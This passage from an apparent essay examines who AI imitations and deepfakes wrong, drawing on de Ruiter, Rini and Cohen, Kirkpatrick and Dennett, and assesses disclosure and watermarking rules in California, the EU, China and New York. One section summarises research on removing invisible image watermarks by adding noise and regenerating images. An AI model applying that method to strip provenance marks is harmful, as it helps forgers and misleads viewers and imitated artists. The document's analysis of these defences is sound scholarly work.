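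The man on the forum is harder to blame than the man at dinner, who bought the watch to mislead people. The man on the forum posted an AI-generated picture without saying how it was made. If people there normally say when a picture is AI-generated, his silence misled readers. If they don't, readers assumed the picture wasn't AI-generated, though he had given them no particular reason to.

Even if he did wrong his readers, the wrong was slight, since most of them will never care who drew the mayor and a one-line correction would fix it. The illustrator, who may have lost a commission, matters only indirectly in this account, as someone affected by other people's mistakes. Defenders of this account could reply that spreading a false belief about a person wrongs that person too, as defamation does. That is plausible, but then they have accepted that the onlooker isn't the only victim, or the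 main one.

### The person imitated

De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not wrong in themselves. She judges each one by whether the person shown would object, whether it deceives viewers, and why somebody made it. She thinks the distinctive wrong of deepfakes is using digital data of people's faces or voices to portray them in ways they would reject, which violates what she calls a right to *digital self-representation*. This right covers only highly realistic footage, so it doesn't let people dictate how others portray them in general.

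De Ruiter's argument starts from Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means to an end. She thinks Kant alone cannot explain why a fake of someone's face is so disturbing, because he identifies the self with the mind and the will. She therefore draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that we are our bodies rather than having them. Other people recognise us by our faces and voices, and we use both to show who we are. One woman who had found herself in a sexual deepfake wanted to shout "That's not me!", and another said it felt wrong to see her face where it shouldn't be. De Ruiter concludes that such a video would wrong the woman even if she were the only person who ever saw it.

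Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, also hold that a deepfake can hurt the person shown without deceiving anyone. They retell a probably untrue legend in which the young Lyndon Johnson tells his campaign manager to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. The manager objects that nobody will believe it. Johnson agrees, but wants to make the opponent deny it. In their modern version, someone makes a video. Most viewers realise it is probably fake, but comedians show it and reporters hint at it until the politician has to hold a press conference. Rini and Cohen call this *illocutionary harm*, which means illegitimately forcing someone to say something she would rather not have said.

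A deepfake can harm the person it depicts even when what they say in it is true. Rini and Cohen imagine a deepfake from 2001 in which the actress Portia de Rossi announces that she is a lesbian. She was, and tabloid photographs had already hinted at it, but she was not ready to discuss it. She could avoid commenting on the photographs, but a fake video of her announcing it would have forced her either to lie or to come out.

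The mayor's recording could work in the same way. Even if every voter knows that the confession is artificial, a local reporter may ask him whether he has ever taken a bribe, now that the subject has come up. A drawn cartoon of the mayor pocketing an envelope could lead to the same question, so this harm doesn't by itself distinguish deepfakes from the satire that politicians have always had to put up with. Rini and Cohen accept that older methods can cause this harm, but they think deepfakes make it much easier to cause and will bring it to ordinary people with jealous colleagues or former partners.

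In one of Rini and Cohen's examples, the person imitated is also the person deceived. Psychologists showed people faked videos of themselves cheating in a gambling game, and participants signed false confessions, many inventing reasons why they might have cheated. Rini and Cohen fear that someone could use a long series of slightly altered videos to destroy a person's confidence in her own memory.

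Kirkpatrick wants an explanation of the wrong that doesn't depend on anyone seeing the fake. He argues that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their image, and that this interest matters apart from any harm they suffer. If a man owes his friend £50, and the friend steals his chequebook, forges his signature on a cheque for exactly that amount and cashes it, the friend has received only what he was due. He has still wronged him by making a decision that was the man's to make. Kirkpatrick thinks that somebody who generates a performance from another person's face wrongs that person in the same way. He therefore thinks that labelling the performance as artificial doesn't remove the wrong, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible.

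The comparison is weaker than it looks when a fake is labelled from the start. A forged cheque moves money because it passes for a real one, and even if the bank catches the forger, he has still tried to use his friend's account. If he had written "joke, not a real cheque" across it and pinned it to the wall, it would be hard to say that he had usurped anything. Kirkpatrick would answer that the face itself is the resource the maker took, even if he labelled the fake. But that claim is the one in dispute, and the cheque example doesn't support it.

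His account also does little to explain how the illustrator was wronged, because the right he defends is over a person's biometric identity, mainly the face and voice. He bases that right on a broader interest in being the only source of whatever other people attribute to us, and the people on the forum did attribute the caricature to her. If violating that interest were enough to wrong her, a human forger would wrong her as much as a machine would, and the wrong would again depend on someone being mistaken.

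### The displaced rival

Rival sellers get the least sympathy of any victims in most discussions of deepfakes, but they may be the oldest kind of victim in trademark law. Zhao cites Mark McKenna's historical argument that trademark law traditionally protected producers from competitors who illegitimately diverted their trade. *Lexmark* fits that history because the plaintiff was a company whose customers might have left after hearing a false claim.

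On this view, a rival has a complaint only if he lost the customer wrongfully. Anna's honest competitors can point to her late disclosure, but the caricaturist across town cannot point to a similar fault in the man who used the image tool. The rival's complaint therefore depends on a wrong to somebody else, or on a wrong in how the competitor made the product.

Zhao argues that courts often don't ask whether anybody lost trade. She examined all 58 federal district court opinions up to the end of 2020 that ruled on post-sale confusion and either decided the claim or granted a preliminary injunction. Courts weigh factors such as how similar the marks are and whether the defendant meant to benefit from the other company's mark, and the finding on intent came close to deciding the case. Zhao concludes that judges are mainly punishing people for trying to profit from somebody else's trademark,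 and that they should impose liability only when the confusion causes economic harm.

The numbers alone don't prove that judges are moralising. A company that sets out to copy a rival's mark will often copy it well, so a judge might reasonably treat intent as evidence that onlookers were likely to be confused. Evidence of actual confusion was also among the strongest factors, both for and against the trademark owner, which suggests that judges do care about what onlookers believe. Zhao's reading of what the judges wrote about intent supports her charge better than the numbers do.

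Zhao's opening example gives her argument less support. In 2021 Nike sued the art collective MSCHF over "Satan Shoes", genuine Nike Air Max shoes that MSCHF had bought, marked with a pentagram and filled with red liquid in the soles. MSCHF sold them only through its own app, so the buyers knew who had made the changes, but Nike pointed to people online who blamed Nike and swore never to buy from it again. Eighteen months earlier MSCHF had sold "Jesus Shoes" made from the same model, and Nike had done nothing. Zhao observes that if the aim were to give the public reliable information about origin, Nike should have objected to both. But a company that sues only when it is losing customers is doing much what her own rule would have it do.

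If Zhao is right about the judges, they have found fault without identifying anyone who was wronged. A café that opens beside a theatre profits from an audience it did nothing to attract, and nobody thinks it wrongs the theatre. Profiting from a person in this way looks worse. Grammarly sold advice under Julia Angwin's name, and proof that she had lost no readers would not have satisfied her. The difference seems to be in what the imitator used. Nike has a reputation but no face or voice through which it lives among other people, so de Ruiter's reasons for protecting a face and voice do not apply to the shape of a shoe. One can therefore agree with Zhao that a shoemaker should have to prove harm and still think that Angwin should not have to.

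### The public

In May 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett published an essay in *The Atlantic* on what he called counterfeit people, AI systems that can pass for human beings online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes its main proposals. Dennett wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and "passing along" those that others had made. He wanted AI output to carry a watermark, similar to the pattern on most of the world's currencies that helps machines detect copies, so that phones and televisions could recognise it and display a warning. He also called for severe penalties for anyone who removed the watermark, and for companies to be liable when other people misused their products.

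Dennett thought the victim is society. He believed that people cannot help treating anything that talks sensibly as a person, and that once they could no longer tell who was real, the damage to trust would be enormous. They might let the owners of these systems lead them, or simply stop paying attention. His worry also applies to Anna, who copies nobody. The person who encounters one counterfeit loses little, but everybody then has to be more suspicious of voices on the phone.

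Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, questions the comparison with money. He doubts that counterfeit coins did society much harm, though they did harm the sovereign, who wanted taxes in the currency he used to pay his soldiers and officials. In many periods, counterfeits helped trade when gold and silver were scarce. Governments stopped executing counterfeiters in the nineteenth century, as power moved to parliaments. Schliesser agrees that AI systems built to fool people are a risk, but he fears that an exaggerated response would damage trust and lead to a surveillance society.

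Tim Worstall, commenting on Schliesser's post, drew a distinction that also fits AI imitation. Some counterfeiters made coins from cheap metal, which cheated whoever accepted them. Others used the proper metal but bypassed the king's mint, which cheated only the king of his fee. An undisclosed AI voice, the kind of imitation Dennett's argument is about, resembles the cheap-metal coin. A clearly labelled clone of a singer who never agreed to it resembles the coin made outside the mint, because the listener gets what he expects and only the singer has lost control over who may use her voice.

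Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes how much harm widely available fakes would do, and argues that in democracies with sophisticated mass media, whether they cause serious harm depends heavily on circumstances. Marcus, in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, thinks the case for Dennett's ban has only become stronger since 2023, given how cheaply anybody can now fake a person's appearance. Fakes have become cheaper and more convincing, but that alone doesn't show that trust has fallen as a result.

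No single person has the authority to release an imitator from a duty owed to the public at large. Breaching that duty is more like polluting a river than breaking a promise, so it suits criminal law or regulation better than a private lawsuit.

### Six test cases

These four accounts lead to different conclusions when the user knows the imitation is artificial. The table shows whether each one, taken alone, implies that someone is wronged.

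| Case | Onlooker | Person imitated | Rival seller | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private fake that nobody else sees | No | Kirkpatrick: yes | No | No |
| Labelled imitation of a dead person | No | Depends on consent | Rarely | No |
| Licensed clone that fools listeners | Yes | No | If it takes trade | Yes |
| Human mimic who is open about it | No | Usually no | No | No |
| Obvious parody in a cloned voice | No | Probably yes | No | No |
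| Pastiche with an honest label | No | No | No | No |

Kirkpatrick discusses a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman. A man makes a sexual deepfake of a woman from pictures she had posted herself, using technology that guarantees she can never find out and nobody else can ever see it. Öhman thinks most people would say the man has done something wrong, and asks how they can say so without also condemning sexual fantasies. Part of his answer is that such a fake belongs to a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick accepts that this makes many deepfakes worse, but objects that a rich white heterosexual man would have the same complaint if somebody made one of him.

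Kirkpatrick distinguishes the fake from a fantasy because the man has processed data from the woman's face to make an object that exists outside his head. Kirkpatrick admits that some readers will see only a fantasy with better equipment, and that the argument then reaches an "intuition stalemate". Someone who cares only about deception or harm has to defend the claim that the man wrongs nobody. They can soften it by pointing out that Öhman's guarantee of privacy doesn't exist in real life. Phones get stolen and couples fall out, so almost every real private fake exposes the woman to a risk that she didn't accept. That is a good reason to condemn real cases, but it makes the wrong depend on how well the man protects his files, which is probably not what the woman would object to first.

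It is unclear whether de Ruiter's account covers a video that only its maker sees. Her case for a right to self-representation depends largely on how other people come to see us, which such a video cannot affect. Rini and Cohen's objection could still apply. They describe men ordering videos of particular actresses as casually as toppings on a pizza, and they object that the maker turns a real woman into a toy, which he could do without ever showing the video to anyone.

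**The dead person.** Before Daniel Dennett died, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and three colleagues built an openly artificial version of him, which Schwitzgebel (2025) describes in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, then asked both the program and Dennett ten philosophical questions. Schwitzgebel thinks the program's answers to one question arguably expressed Dennett's views more faithfully than Dennett's own answer did. Dennett's warning about counterfeit people would not apply to the program, because nobody who knows what it is could mistake it for him.

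If a stranger builds a clearly labelled program that imitates a philosopher without her consent, anyone who thinks imitation is wrong only when it deceives must accept that he may imitate her however he likes. If she is dead, the imitation can wrong her only if it is possible to wrong somebody who no longer exists. De Ruiter would ask the next of kin, because she thinks they are best placed to judge what the dead person wanted. The painter Salvador Dalí had no surviving relatives and left his estate to Spain, so a Spanish foundation authorised a museum in Florida to greet visitors with an artificial Dalí. De Ruiter also mentions a clause in Robin Williams's will that forbids commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years after his death. The clause would stop an advertiser, but not the people who sent his daughter AI videos of him, because that use wasn't commercial.

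Supporters of rules requiring relatives' consent to an imitation of a dead person need to decide why that consent matters, because a daughter's wishes can conflict with her father's will. If relatives' permission is only evidence of what the dead person wanted, they cannot permit an imitation he had refused. If it matters because an imitation can hurt them, they should be able to refuse one he had allowed.

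Suppose a singer licenses her voice to an insurance company, and her AI clone phones her fans, talks to them warmly and never mentions that it is artificial. Kirkpatrick's account concerns only the singer's authority, so it implies that she is not wronged, because she agreed to everything. He doesn't deny that deceiving the fans is a further wrong, but his theory doesn't explain it. De Ruiter's theory does explain it, because she considers deception separately.

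De Ruiter also gives an example in which the problem is neither lack of consent nor deception. A politician secretly orders a fake recording of himself insulting a minority. Everyone can recognise it as a deepfake, so he can disown it, but he hopes the resulting tension will win him votes. She still thinks it wrong because of what he intends.

The insurance calls show that the people who are wronged may not be the ones who can sue. The singer has no complaint. The fans do, but they cannot sue under the Lanham Act because they are consumers. Only another insurer might have a claim under the Act, if it could show that the calls made false statements and took its customers. If trademark law exists to protect the public, that protection would depend here on a competitor's lawsuit.

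Kirkpatrick distinguishes depicting a person from simulating one. A hobbyist who paints a celebrity from a photograph interprets her face through his own skill, whereas a deepfake program uses the face as raw material. By the same reasoning, an impressionist who tells his audience he is imitating George Carlin wrongs nobody, but a program that produces the same sounds from recordings of Carlin wrongs him.

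This answer needs more defence than Kirkpatrick gives it. He cites Tom Waits's court victory over Frito-Lay to show that the law already recognises a person's authority over their identity. But Frito-Lay had hired a human singer, so no program had processed anything. If Frito-Lay wronged Waits, it did so by making it seem that he had sung in a commercial or by using his identity to sell crisps, neither of which requires a program. The distinction between depiction and simulation may still matter for private fakes, but it cannot fully explain why impersonating someone without permission is wrong.

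The mayor's parody confession tests the same distinction. Kirkpatrick accepts that an animator may draw a crude caricature of a politician in embarrassing situations that never happened. On his view, using a cloned voice to make the same joke would be wrong unless the mayor agreed, and he won't, because the joke mocks him. A well-known video warning about deepfakes raises the same difficulty. Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump until the screen splits and shows the comedian Jordan Peele speaking the words. Kirkpatrick values deepfakes that teach people to be careful, but only with the permission of the person shown. If Obama didn't give it, Kirkpatrick would have to say that a useful public warning wronged him, or accept that a good enough purpose can outweigh the wrong.

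People who object only to deception can easily accept a parody that everyone recognises as fake. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a fake video of Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. His mouth didn't match the rest of his face, and he ended by announcing that the video was fake. According to Rini and Cohen, some people who commented on it still hadn't realised. A satirist can't be to blame for every inattentive viewer, so those who object only to deception must say how many people a parody may fool before it wrongs them.

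A pastiche openly imitates somebody's manner without mocking it. If the man had himself drawn the mayor in the illustrator's style and written "after" and the illustrator's name underneath, there would be no wrong on any of the four accounts. Readers would know who drew it, and they would still credit the illustrator only with drawings she had made. She might lose a commission to him, but only as artists have always lost commissions to their admirers.

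If the man uses the image tool and adds the same caption, the readers are equally well informed, but the toolmaker may have used her drawings as raw material, much as a deepfake program uses a face. One could extend Kirkpatrick's right from faces to drawings to cover this. The extended right would be against the toolmaker, though, as is Judge Chhabria's objection to training on creative work. The man could not satisfy that right by captioning the picture or keeping it to himself.

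## What disclosure rules require and whom they inform

A caption under the mayor's caricature would have told the forum that the illustrator hadn't drawn it, though it could not satisfy a right like that. California, New York, China and the European Union now require notices about AI. Some rules require a company to tell people when they are talking to its AI system. Others require it to put a machine-readable mark in each file, or require whoever publishes the output to label it visibly.

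### Telling the user

California's bot law, SB 1001, passed in 2018 and took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot online to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving them about the content of a message to get them to buy or sell something or to influence their vote. People who use bots aren't liable if they clearly and conspicuously disclose that the bot is a bot. The law defines a bot as an automated online account, so it probably doesn't cover Anna, the furniture company's AI caller, which works by telephone.

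A later California law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. If a reasonable user would take the chatbot for a human, its operator must tell the user that it isn't one. An operator who knows that the user is a minor must also repeat this reminder at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But an operator who gives the required notice meets the disclosure duty even if the chatbot imitates a real singer without the singer's consent.

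The European Union's AI Act is broader. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies that provide conversational AI systems to design them so that people are told they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do not bind courts, but regulators will probably follow them. The Commission would limit the exception to cases where an average person would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. It also thinks that neither a clause in the terms of use nor calling the system an "assistant" is enough. The notice must come by the first interaction, so Anna's ninety seconds without notice would break the rule.

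All three rules are meant to inform the direct user. The European Commission explicitly excludes people who receive AI output from someone else who passes it on, which describes everyone on the forum. The man who ordered the caricature is the only person entitled to the notice, and he already knew the caricature was artificial.

### Marking the file

Article 50 also requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it, and to give people a way to check for the mark. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market extra time, which ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A company that ignores the duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

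The European Commission says the AI Act's rule on marking files benefits everyone likely to come across the content, as well as others, including rightsholders and artists. But onlookers learn nothing from the mark unless they check for it. The Act requires information to reach people by the time of their "first exposure", and for file marks the Commission takes this to mean the moment when somebody wants to verify the content and opens a detection tool. On this reading, a forum reader who admires a caricature and never thinks of checking it has not been exposed, so nobody has failed to inform him under the rule.

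Companies can show that they comply by signing the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which working groups chaired by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann drew up. According to the code, no single kind of mark is yet good enough for most content that can spread online, so signatories generally apply both a digitally signed note in the file's metadata and an invisible *watermark*, a pattern that the software works into the picture itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so passages of more than 200 tokens (very roughly 150 English words) get only a watermark, which the code acknowledges may be less reliable.

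Signatories must offer a free detector, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. Signatories may also record which company's system made the picture, and when. They don't have to record whose style the user asked for, so the mark would show that the illustrator hadn't drawn the mayor but would not give her the credit that Geddes wants for artists.

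### Labelling what people publish

Article 50 also covers people and organisations that use AI professionally, which the AI Act calls deployers. They must label *deep fakes*, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely seem authentic or truthful. They must also label AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The hidden mark in the file doesn't count as a label, because people must be able to notice a label without a special tool.

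The test for a deep fake protects onlookers more than British trademark law does. In *Iconix*, the judges asked what a reasonably observant average consumer would think. The European Commission rejects that approach for deep fakes and asks publishers to consider everyone they can foresee seeing the content, including children and elderly people who know little about AI. Content that would mislead only these groups may still count as a deep fake.

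Suppose the local newspaper had used the image tool to draw the mayor in the illustrator's style. Nobody would mistake the result for a photograph, but on the Commission's reading, a picture that passes for one of the illustrator's drawings could fall under the rule as a deep fake of a drawing. The Commission counts artworks as objects and treats something as existing if it plausibly could exist. It also explains authenticity partly as whether content comes from the source it appears to come from.

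The Commission gives mixed guidance on whether imitating an artist's style can produce a deep fake. It lists AI music resembling an existing artist's individual style among deep fakes that are artistic works, which suggests that such imitation can qualify. It also says that an AI cartoon based on an existing picture of a historical event is not a deep fake, though it doesn't suggest that anyone would take that cartoon for the work of a particular artist. The newspaper might therefore have to label the caricature. Because the caricature is obviously satire, the label wouldn't have to spoil the joke, and a line under the picture would probably be enough.

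The man who posted the caricature doesn't have to add such a label, since the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The European Commission gives the example of a private person who makes deep fakes and spreads them on social media. The forum's owner has no duty either, because a platform that only passes on other people's content is not a deployer. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to keep the marks and labels on content they receive but can't require this under Article 50. The Digital Services Act lists visible marking as one way for very large platforms to reduce the risks they create, but a local forum isn't one of those platforms.

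China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, would apply to the forum. They require AI companies to put metadata in their files and visible or audible labels on much of their output. People who publish AI content must declare it. Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and add a notice next to the post if they find it. If the metadata is missing but the platform detects signs of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI content. The man would have to declare that his caricature was made with AI, and if he didn't, the forum would still have to check the file for metadata.

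Disclosure rules can reduce users' privacy. Users in China can get a file without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but the company must then keep a record for at least six months. Someone who mocks an official might not want that record to exist. The European code leaves private information out of the marks unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks to include it, and it creates no general duty to keep people's prompts.

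New York's law is much narrower. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, with effect from June 2026. It requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously that an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer", defined as one who seems human but isn't recognisable as any real performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. An advertisement with an AI copy of a famous actress therefore falls outside this law and raises a question of consent instead.

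### Whom each rule reaches

The table shows how these rules apply to people whom an AI imitation can affect even when its user isn't deceived. A rule *informs* someone if it lets them know the output is artificial. It *protects* them if it makes other people's mistakes less likely to harm them, without informing them.

| Rule | Misled onlooker | Person imitated | Rival seller | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
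| California bot law (tells the user) | Misses | Misses | Protects, in online sales | Protects, before votes |
| California companion chatbot law (tells the user) | Misses | Misses | Misses | Protects, in part |
| EU conversation rule (tells the user) | Misses | Misses | Protects, against undisclosed bots | Protects, in conversations |
| EU marking rule (marks the file) | Informs, if he checks | Informs, if she checks | Misses | Informs, if people check |
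| EU deep fake rule (labels what is published) | Informs, if a professional made it | Protects, in part | Protects, if buyers care | Informs, in part |
| China's measures (mark and label) | Informs | Protects, in part | Protects, if buyers care | Informs |
| New York synthetic performer law (labels advertisements) | Informs | Misses | Protects, if buyers care | Informs, in advertisements |

None of the rules in the table prevents an imitation that its subject objects to. The European Commission acknowledges this, and says that a label doesn't make a deep fake lawful if the deep fake breaches someone's rights over their image, voice or intellectual property. The EU's new ban on making realistic intimate images of identifiable people, which Jarovsky describes, applies when they haven't consented, so labelling such an image is no defence.

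Rules that require disclosure to the user have the same weakness as Mr Reed's sign saying that his Arsenal scarves were unofficial. The sign did not protect him because it stayed on the stall when customers took the scarves away. A notice on the image tool's web page likewise stays behind when the man posts the picture. The High Court let Stability AI rely on what users had read on such pages, but only because Getty had not extended its case to anyone else.

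File marks and visible labels are meant to keep the disclosure attached to the content when it is shared. Metadata is easily removed, and only a machine can detect a watermark. People can see a visible label, but even that may not be enough if it is small. The copied clock in *Mastercrafters* had its real maker's name on the dial, and Judge Frank thought visitors to the buyer's home would miss it.

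### Whether the marks survive

A screenshot saves what is on the screen as a new file, without the original's metadata. Reposting can also remove metadata, because platforms often process uploaded files. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social media platforms. The file carried metadata about its origin, but only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

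The newspaper tested only one video, and did so before the EU's duty applied. Platforms may do better now, but Article 50 still doesn't require them to keep the metadata, so whether it survives is largely up to them.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Signatories of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* must, as far as technically feasible, ensure that their marks and detectors together withstand cropping, rotation, compression, screenshots, file format changes, and printing and scanning. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may test their marks against their own benchmarks, though regulators can review the results.

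People can also remove watermarks on purpose. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues added random noise to marked pictures and then had an image model reconstruct them. The results looked much like the originals, but the noise had destroyed most of the hidden pattern. This removed one particularly tough watermark from 93 to 99 percent of the pictures, whereas ordinary alterations such as compression and blurring removed it from no more than 3 percent.

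The difference between those figures matters more than either of them. A good watermark will probably survive ordinary alterations, such as cropping a caricature before posting it. But the person who sold fake Hanukas had a reason to remove the mark, and a tool to do it would have cost him little. File marking is therefore much better at correcting the false impressions that careless users create than at catching forgers.

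Some pictures may never get a mark. The imitation of Kim Jung Gi that 5you released was a model, not a finished app. The AI Act's transparency duties cover open-source AI systems, but the European Commission exempts free, open-source components, including models, that are not themselves AI systems. The duty to mark pictures would fall on whoever built a product from the model. A hobbyist who ran the model on his own computer might have no marking software installed.

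When the mark does survive, an onlooker still has to check for it. Suppose 1,200 people on the forum think the illustrator drew the mayor, and 2 percent of them, or 24 people, check. If the detector works nine times in ten, about 22 people learn the truth and the other 1,178 don't. These figures are invented, but checking alone would correct most of the mistakes only if an implausibly large share of people checked.

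Members of the forum, unlike pedestrians on a street, can talk to one another. If one person checks the caricature and replies that it is AI-generated, hundreds may read the reply. This works less well once people have shared the picture elsewhere without the thread. The person checking also has to know which company's detector to use, since each mark normally needs its own. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a solution, such as a public signpost in the file or one shared detector.

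Viewers can read a visible label without a detector, but anyone can crop it out. The code therefore asks professional users to embed an "AI" icon in the content, or display it so that it appears embedded, and suggests placing it in the top right corner of a picture. For video, they must show the icon at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that a clip or screenshot from the middle is more likely to include it. This would have helped anyone who saw only a clip from the middle of the George Carlin special. An audio recording must open with a spoken disclaimer, followed by reminders where appropriate.

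### Fakes that come with a warning

A label may not undo the effect of a fake, even if it stays attached and everyone reads it. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Participants watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to a crime or a moral failing, then were asked whether the person was guilty. Some had been warned beforehand that the video was fake.

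The video in the first two experiments resembles the imaginary recording of the mayor. The supplement to an earlier version, *Seeing is Believing*, describes a fictional local politician, John Carter, sitting in a noisy bar with a glass of wine and talking quietly to somebody out of shot. The clip lasts a minute and starts and stops abruptly, as if cut from a longer recording.

Many participants who had read the warning still relied on the video when judging his guilt. Some of them said they believed the warning, so the result can't be explained by people missing or doubting it. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. They first found it with ordinary misinformation, which people keep using in their reasoning after accepting a correction.

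The design probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. John Carter doesn't exist, so participants knew almost nothing about him except what the video showed. People who are shown a confession and then asked whether the man is guilty may also reasonably suppose that the confession is relevant. Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out explanations of this sort. The mayor's voters have other evidence about him and nobody is asking them to judge his guilt, though they might hear the recording more than once.

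Experiments on political deepfakes in the United States and the Netherlands, which used a different design, give some support to this. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, participants found the fakes far less believable than genuine articles, probably because the politicians in them said such bizarre things. Some participants had read tips on spotting false news beforehand, and others saw a point-by-point fact-check afterwards. The videos still damaged the politicians' reputations, so disbelieving a fake evidently doesn't stop people from thinking less of the person in it.

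This evidence matters for the person imitated because the usual argument for labels assumes that a fake harms him only through false beliefs, so correcting those beliefs removes the harm. If a viewer can know that the mayor never confessed and still trust him less, a label gives him only part of the protection the argument assumes.

The experiments are harder to apply to the illustrator. A confession is a vivid claim about someone's character, while the caricature implies only that she drew it and perhaps that she is getting worse. An editor who reads "AI-generated" has a simple reason to dismiss that idea. But the label does nothing about an editor who is tired of her style after seeing too many pictures in it. Experiments on confessions can't settle which reaction is more common, but it would be fairly cheap to show art editors labelled and unlabelled imitations and ask what they would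 pay the artist.

### Unlabelled fakes

Labelling some fakes could also make the unlabelled ones more convincing. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In an experiment with 5,271 people, they attached warnings to some false headlines. Compared with a control group that saw no warnings, people believed the headlines with warnings somewhat less and the false headlines without warnings more. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, with 1,568 people, on what they were willing to share.

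This reaction is reasonable. Suppose a visitor knows that a website has 500 drawings by people and 500 by AI, but can't tell them apart by looking. If none are labelled, each drawing has a 50 percent chance of being human work. If 60 percent of the AI drawings are labelled as AI, the unlabelled drawings include 500 by people and 200 by AI, so each has a 71 percent chance of being human work.

| AI drawings with labels | Unlabelled AI drawings | Chance that an unlabelled drawing is human | Expected number of AI drawings taken for human |
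|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 60% | 200 | 71% | 143 |
| 95% | 25 | 95% | 24 |

The last column assumes that the share of unlabelled drawings visitors judge to be human work matches the share that really is. Visitors then make far fewer mistakes in total when AI drawings are labelled, and they doubt the illustrator's real drawings less often. But they are also more likely to believe each fake that escapes labelling, so an artist whose imitator is a forger is worse off than she would be if nobody labelled anything.

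The EU's rules could produce this pattern because they exempt private posters. If newspapers and advertisers must label their AI pictures and the man on the forum doesn't have to, readers who get used to labels may assume that a person drew his unlabelled picture of the mayor. The effect may be small, because Pennycook and colleagues studied warnings that headlines were false, and an AI label doesn't imply that anyone is lying. Readers who know that the duty binds only professionals could also allow for that, though few will have read the exemption.

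Their second experiment suggests a remedy. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, people were slightly less willing than the control group, rather than more willing, to share false headlines without warnings. An artist could do the equivalent by putting a digital signature in the files of her own drawings, so that people would have reason to doubt an unsigned one. Unlike the signatures that ChatGPT copied from *New Yorker* cartoons, a digital signature would be extremely hard to forge. But a screenshot would remove it along with the rest of the metadata, and the artist would have to do the work of answering imitations she didn't ask for.

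### The case for disclosure

Disclosure rules still have a good deal in their favour, and they are cheap to follow. The EU offers its "AI" icon free, and a toolmaker that has built a watermark can put it on every picture at little extra cost. The bigger cost is lost sales, since Luo and colleagues found that customers bought far less from a chatbot that disclosed itself at the start. But a company has no obvious right to sales that depend on hiding a fact its customers care about.

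Disclosure rules also leave people free to speak. A consent rule would let the mayor block the caricature, and a rule against copying styles would let the illustrator block it. A labelling rule lets the man make his joke and requires him, at most, to add a few words. Artists who work in someone else's style and satirists who need a recognisable face can continue their work.

This argument is weaker if the label is intrusive. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes. The law exempted parodies only if they had a label in text at least as large as any other text on the screen. The video in that case was a mock campaign advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, and the label would have filled the screen. The EU's lighter rule for satire seems designed to avoid this, but onlookers tend to miss discreet labels.

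Rules that require companies to tell users they are dealing with an AI protect those users from a real wrong, although the table shows that the rules do not protect onlookers or the person imitated. A woman who explains her debts to a lender's bot before learning that it is a bot has been wronged, and the lender owes her an explanation whether or not it owes one to anyone else. It would be unfair to criticise California's companion chatbot law for failing to help illustrators, because that is not its purpose. But a company that has told its users may still be responsible for harm to other people.

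File marking gives the illustrator evidence she has never had before. If an editor thinks she drew the mayor badly, she can run the picture through the toolmaker's detector. Signatories of the code must let her download the result as a digitally signed record that identifies the picture and the time of the check, and she can send that to the editor. Jason Seiler, by contrast, could only deny that he had drawn the caricature with his name on it. If the toolmaker hasn't marked its pictures, she can also complain to a regulator, as the AI Act allows anyone to do who has grounds to think somebody has broken it. The regulator can fine the company, but the Act gives her no share of the fine.

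She has to find the picture first, and an editor who has quietly decided not to call her will never ask for the record. The record will help her most when someone accuses her openly, as Sarah Andersen's readers did when they saw the altered comics.

Human novelists might gain more from a visible label than illustrators would, because people buying novels decide alone and can't ask a forum. None of the AI-heavy novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues found on Amazon disclosed how they were made. The EU's rules would leave most such books without a visible label, since the European Commission gives AI-generated fantasy novels as an example of text that publishers need not label. The Commission does require a label on a self-published AI book about climate change that no competent person has reviewed. The software that generated a novel must still watermark the text, but readers will not run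 a detector on a book before buying it.

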